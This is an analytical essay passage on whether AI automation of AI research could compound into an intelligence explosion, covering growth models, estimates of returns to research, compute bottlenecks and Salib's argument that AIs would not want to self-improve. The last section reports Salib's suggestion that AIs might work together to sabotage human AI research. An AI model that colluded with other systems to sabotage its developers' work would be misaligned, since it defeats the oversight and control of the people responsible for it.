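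Doubters answer that AI most easily learns the abilities that are easiest to measure. Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the study of unpublished papers, was not surprised that METR's models did badly on open-ended tasks. Owen and Bye think AI is still far from automating AI research, though they call its progress exceptionally fast. Their colleague Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

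One of Jaffe and Sherburn's results also suggests a later date. They asked models to predict the outcomes of 1,173 experiments, a skill that would let a researcher skip many experiments. The best models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction possible. If the trend since GPT-4 continues, models would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030.

People who expected slow progress have made mistakes too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate of progress is well above that, although the lower end of its range isn't.

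All these dates also assume that the companies keep going as fast as they can. In September 2026, when OpenAI reported how much of its research it had handed to AI, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said publicly that he hoped for a slowdown.

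## Whether early gains compound: growth models and bottlenecks

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. A partly capable AI might speed up research once and leave it at the new speed, or each improvement might bring the next one sooner. Which of these happens depends largely on how much of the work people still have to do.

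### The work that is left

Suppose a project takes ten weeks and AI makes half of the work instantaneous. The other half still takes five weeks, so the project goes at most twice as fast. If AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous, one week is left and the limit is ten times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the general limit as 1 / (1 − a), where a is the share of the work that AI makes instantaneous. The last few tasks are very important because going from 90% to 95% doubles the limit, as much as going from nothing to 50% does.

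The limit is looser if plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If AI can run a thousand cheap experiments, for example, people may not have to choose among them so carefully. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with the formula

1 / (1 − a)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily research tasks can replace one another. At σ = 0 they can't, and the limits are two and ten, as before. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, automating half the tasks could raise research output almost sixfold, and automating 90% could raise it more than 360-fold. But those figures assume unlimited computing power to run the AI, and the 0.61 comes from a general economic model of automation, not from measurements inside AI companies.

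These limits depend on which tasks a system can do, not on how it compares with a person overall, so they apply to systems well below human level.

### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

In 2013 Yudkowsky described the general problem as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent an AI becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. He sketched three possible outcomes.

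In a fizzle, each further gain takes exponentially more work, so an AI that does w units of work on itself gains only log(w). Reinvesting that gain raises the total only to log(w + log(w)). With natural logarithms, a million units of work produce a gain of 13.8, and reinvesting it adds about 0.00001.

Yudkowsky uses "combustion" for the case where returns are slightly better than one for one, as they seem to have been in the world economy. AI then raises the rate of growth gradually, because any one system contributes very little compared with the rest of the economy. He thought this was roughly Hanson's view.

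In an explosion, returns are large and fast. Yudkowsky's argument for this outcome again relies on an AI being able to redesign itself, which people can't do. He also notes that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took for the previous step, though he calls this comparison heavily oversimplified.

The speed of the returns matters as well as their size. In the Chicago reactor, the neutron level doubled only every two minutes because the reaction would have died out without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that arrived late. If the other neutrons alone had produced the same rate of multiplication, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that finds a better algorithm can use it almost at once, but one that needs better chips may have to wait for a new factory.

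Yudkowsky did not measure these returns, but he called for others to write down explicit return curves that historical evidence could disprove. Much of the later work does this with equations from the economics of innovation.

### How long each doubling takes

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, models what happens once AI can do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. In the model, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up research. But improvements get harder to find, since developers can make each one only once. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data.

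The returns parameter r says which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which means all the research done so far. If S is efficiency and E is cumulative effort, then S grows in proportion to E^r. To double S, researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. However, the chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, who get through that research twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore

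2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, so progress accelerates. With r = 0.7, each takes about 35% longer. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

The table shows how much difference this makes if the first doubling takes a month and r stays constant. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
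|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times as long | about 1,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 11 weeks |

An r below one puts no ceiling on the total improvement, unlike a gain per round below one. At r = 0.7, progress slows, but software would still become about 30 times as efficient in the first year. Forethought thinks this might be similar to current yearly progress from software and hardware together.

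At r = 1.2, the formula gives an impossible result, because the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into just over nine months. In reality, r would fall as software approached its physical limits. Ord adds that such growth requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero, and training a new model can take months. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for instance, they could make each run three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model.

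Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjust the model because doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles what they achieve. Researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share the chips for experiments. With this adjustment, the ratio of each doubling time to the last becomes 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The paper's median assumptions give p = 0.3, so at r = 1.2 each doubling takes 97% as long as the last instead of 89%. Whether progress accelerates still depends only on r, but any acceleration is much more gradual.

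These models apply only once AI has replaced human researchers. Ord also points out that they describe AI becoming more efficient rather than more intelligent, so the result is an explosion of labour. That is a serious gap for a system below human level. A company that could run a thousand times as many copies of GPT-3 would still have needed people to write its training code.

### Estimates of r

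Researchers can estimate r from the years when people did all the research, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, where the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard halved about every nine months. It measured effort by the number of researchers and estimated r at about 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same approach gave 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Tadepalli lists a later estimate of 1.9 for language models, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2.

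Most of these figures are above one, but hardware was improving over the same years and may explain part of the result. Forethought's best guess for r was between 1 and 4 with improving hardware, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware.

Davidson and Houlden started from the image recognition figure and adjusted it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
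| Starting figure from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompting add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new, larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, and put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%. Every adjustment in the table is larger than the difference between their final estimate of 1.2 and 1, and removing either of the two upward adjustments would have brought the estimate below one. Several adjustments are largely guesswork, as they acknowledge, so the estimate gives little reason to think r is above one rather than below it.

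Tadepalli's own estimate of r is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. It is the yearly growth of efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) divided by the growth of research staff (0.86). The 0.92 is pooled from four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. Using the lowest instead would give an r of about 0.1.

That lowest estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 came from changes that help more as models get larger. If that is a general feature of AI research, software progress could slow sharply once hardware stops growing. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that developers looked for methods suited to large models because they were building larger ones. With fixed hardware,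 they might look for different methods.

### Are there enough chips to test the ideas?

If a company had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers might have to wait for experiments to finish. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. It uses data on staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years from 2014 to 2024.

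Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies shifted heavily towards it, as they would if they could easily use it in place of labour. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. Any figure above 1% means that labour and computing power are good substitutes, so AI researchers might be able to keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

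But the best models also grew much larger. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, each experiment became more expensive, and the companies may have bought more computing power just to keep running the same number. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate fell from 2.6 to −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also increases.

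So 27 yearly records from four companies support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so the second result depends on a weak assumption that it was always one third of training computing. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same every year, and they say it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would have little effect on the result if the true ratio had been constant, but there is hardly any public data on whether it was.

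Forethought had already suggested several ways to work around a shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for a given kind of experiment. AI researchers could design experiments more carefully and stop bad ones early. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

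In Whitfill and Wu's model, if companies use each gain in efficiency to build a stronger AI, a full-scale experiment still needs as many chips as before. Small experiments help, but a fixed advantage from them doesn't change whether progress keeps accelerating. To sustain the acceleration, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. The TasteVal results are encouraging because newer models needed much less computing power than older ones to get equally good research results. However, TasteVal used only small experiments, so it didn't test whether their results would hold at full scale.

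In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers thought that having a tenth as much computing power would slow them down by only 40%. Davidson and Houlden still assume a large bottleneck. In their model, AI that multiplies research labour by 900 makes software progress only about 8 times as fast at first, with a range of 2 to 32.

A more basic conflict is that AI systems that do research run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI said the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but companies may soon have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments.

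Cunningham and colleagues consider Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and propose a direct test. A company could randomly give its teams different amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. They say using AI labour would make the test cheaper. It would also cover the case in which AI can fully replace researchers, which Whitfill and Wu could only assume.

### Compounding before full automation

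Tadepalli's model is more relevant to a weak system because in it some research always remains for people. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough and also becomes efficient quickly enough to do them in large numbers, and neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It is implausible that first-year computer science students, or weak AIs, could do better research than Radford just because there were enough of them.

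Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI takes over new tasks. If research tasks vary in length the way METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. This is several times as fast as the model requires, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. In simulations that allow for errors in all the inputs, both conditions hold 49% of the time, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

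The 60% is probably too high. The model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, but METR found that AI models did badly at designing tests and judging arguments, which are hard for reasons other than length. If much of AI research is like that, human work could remain a bottleneck for longer than Tadepalli estimates.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a simpler check, based on Epoch AI's capability index, that also works before full automation. They assume that doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of algorithms, which adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must at least double research productivity, a gain of roughly 15% per point.

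The actual gain seems to be lower than the threshold of 15% per point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as its staff survey suggested, the gain was about 9% per point. The survey figure is probably too high. To reach 15% per point, AI would have had to make them about nine times as productive. AI can still speed up research below this threshold, but the acceleration wouldn't last unless companies kept adding staff and chips.

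But the return per point has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues say the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a seed AI would start slowly. It also means a loop that is too weak today could become strong enough later.

Even then, AI might improve rapidly at only some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely for tasks with quick, reliable checks, such as making algorithms faster, than for everything an adult does. The rapid improvement could also end early. For example, if low-level chip code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, even a very intelligent AI can at most double its speed. An AI could therefore become extremely good at improving parts of its own training and still fall short of human level.

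### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

These models assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor, gives a reason to doubt this. People worry that a more capable AI could have goals that conflict with theirs, and Salib argues that an AI would have the same problem with an improved version of itself. His argument doesn't require an AI to have real fears or desires, only to act as if it did.

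The AI could try to pass on its goals by training its successor with the same scoring rule that people used to train it. But a system can learn a goal that only resembles the rule. Suppose people reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into the right shape. Its successor, trained with the same rule, might discover that casting is faster and learn to value that instead. The successor would score better under the rule but fail by the first AI's own standard. Making exact copies might not help either, because the copies would compete if each one's goal were to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself.

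Salib thinks recognising this danger is easier than improving AI, which is in turn easier than reliably giving a more capable system the right goals. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has worked out how to set the goals reliably. If AI acquires these abilities in the same order, it will recognise the danger before it can improve itself, and will have reason to wait until it can do so safely. He predicts that progress would level off for a time at about human level, at least if the decision were up to the AIs.

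That is a large condition. Salib accepts that people could keep improving AI themselves, although he thinks AIs might work together to sabotage that research. An AI may also explain a danger without acting on it. GPT-4 could explain this one in 2024, yet later models have helped build their successors. The argument is even weaker for programs like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which changed its scaffold but not its language model or any goals the model had learned.

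A weak system might begin improving itself before it could recognise the danger, and Salib expects it to stop once it does. Since ordinary people can follow the argument, a system would probably recognise the danger somewhere near human level. Even if Salib is right, then, this would do little to prevent AI from reaching that level.
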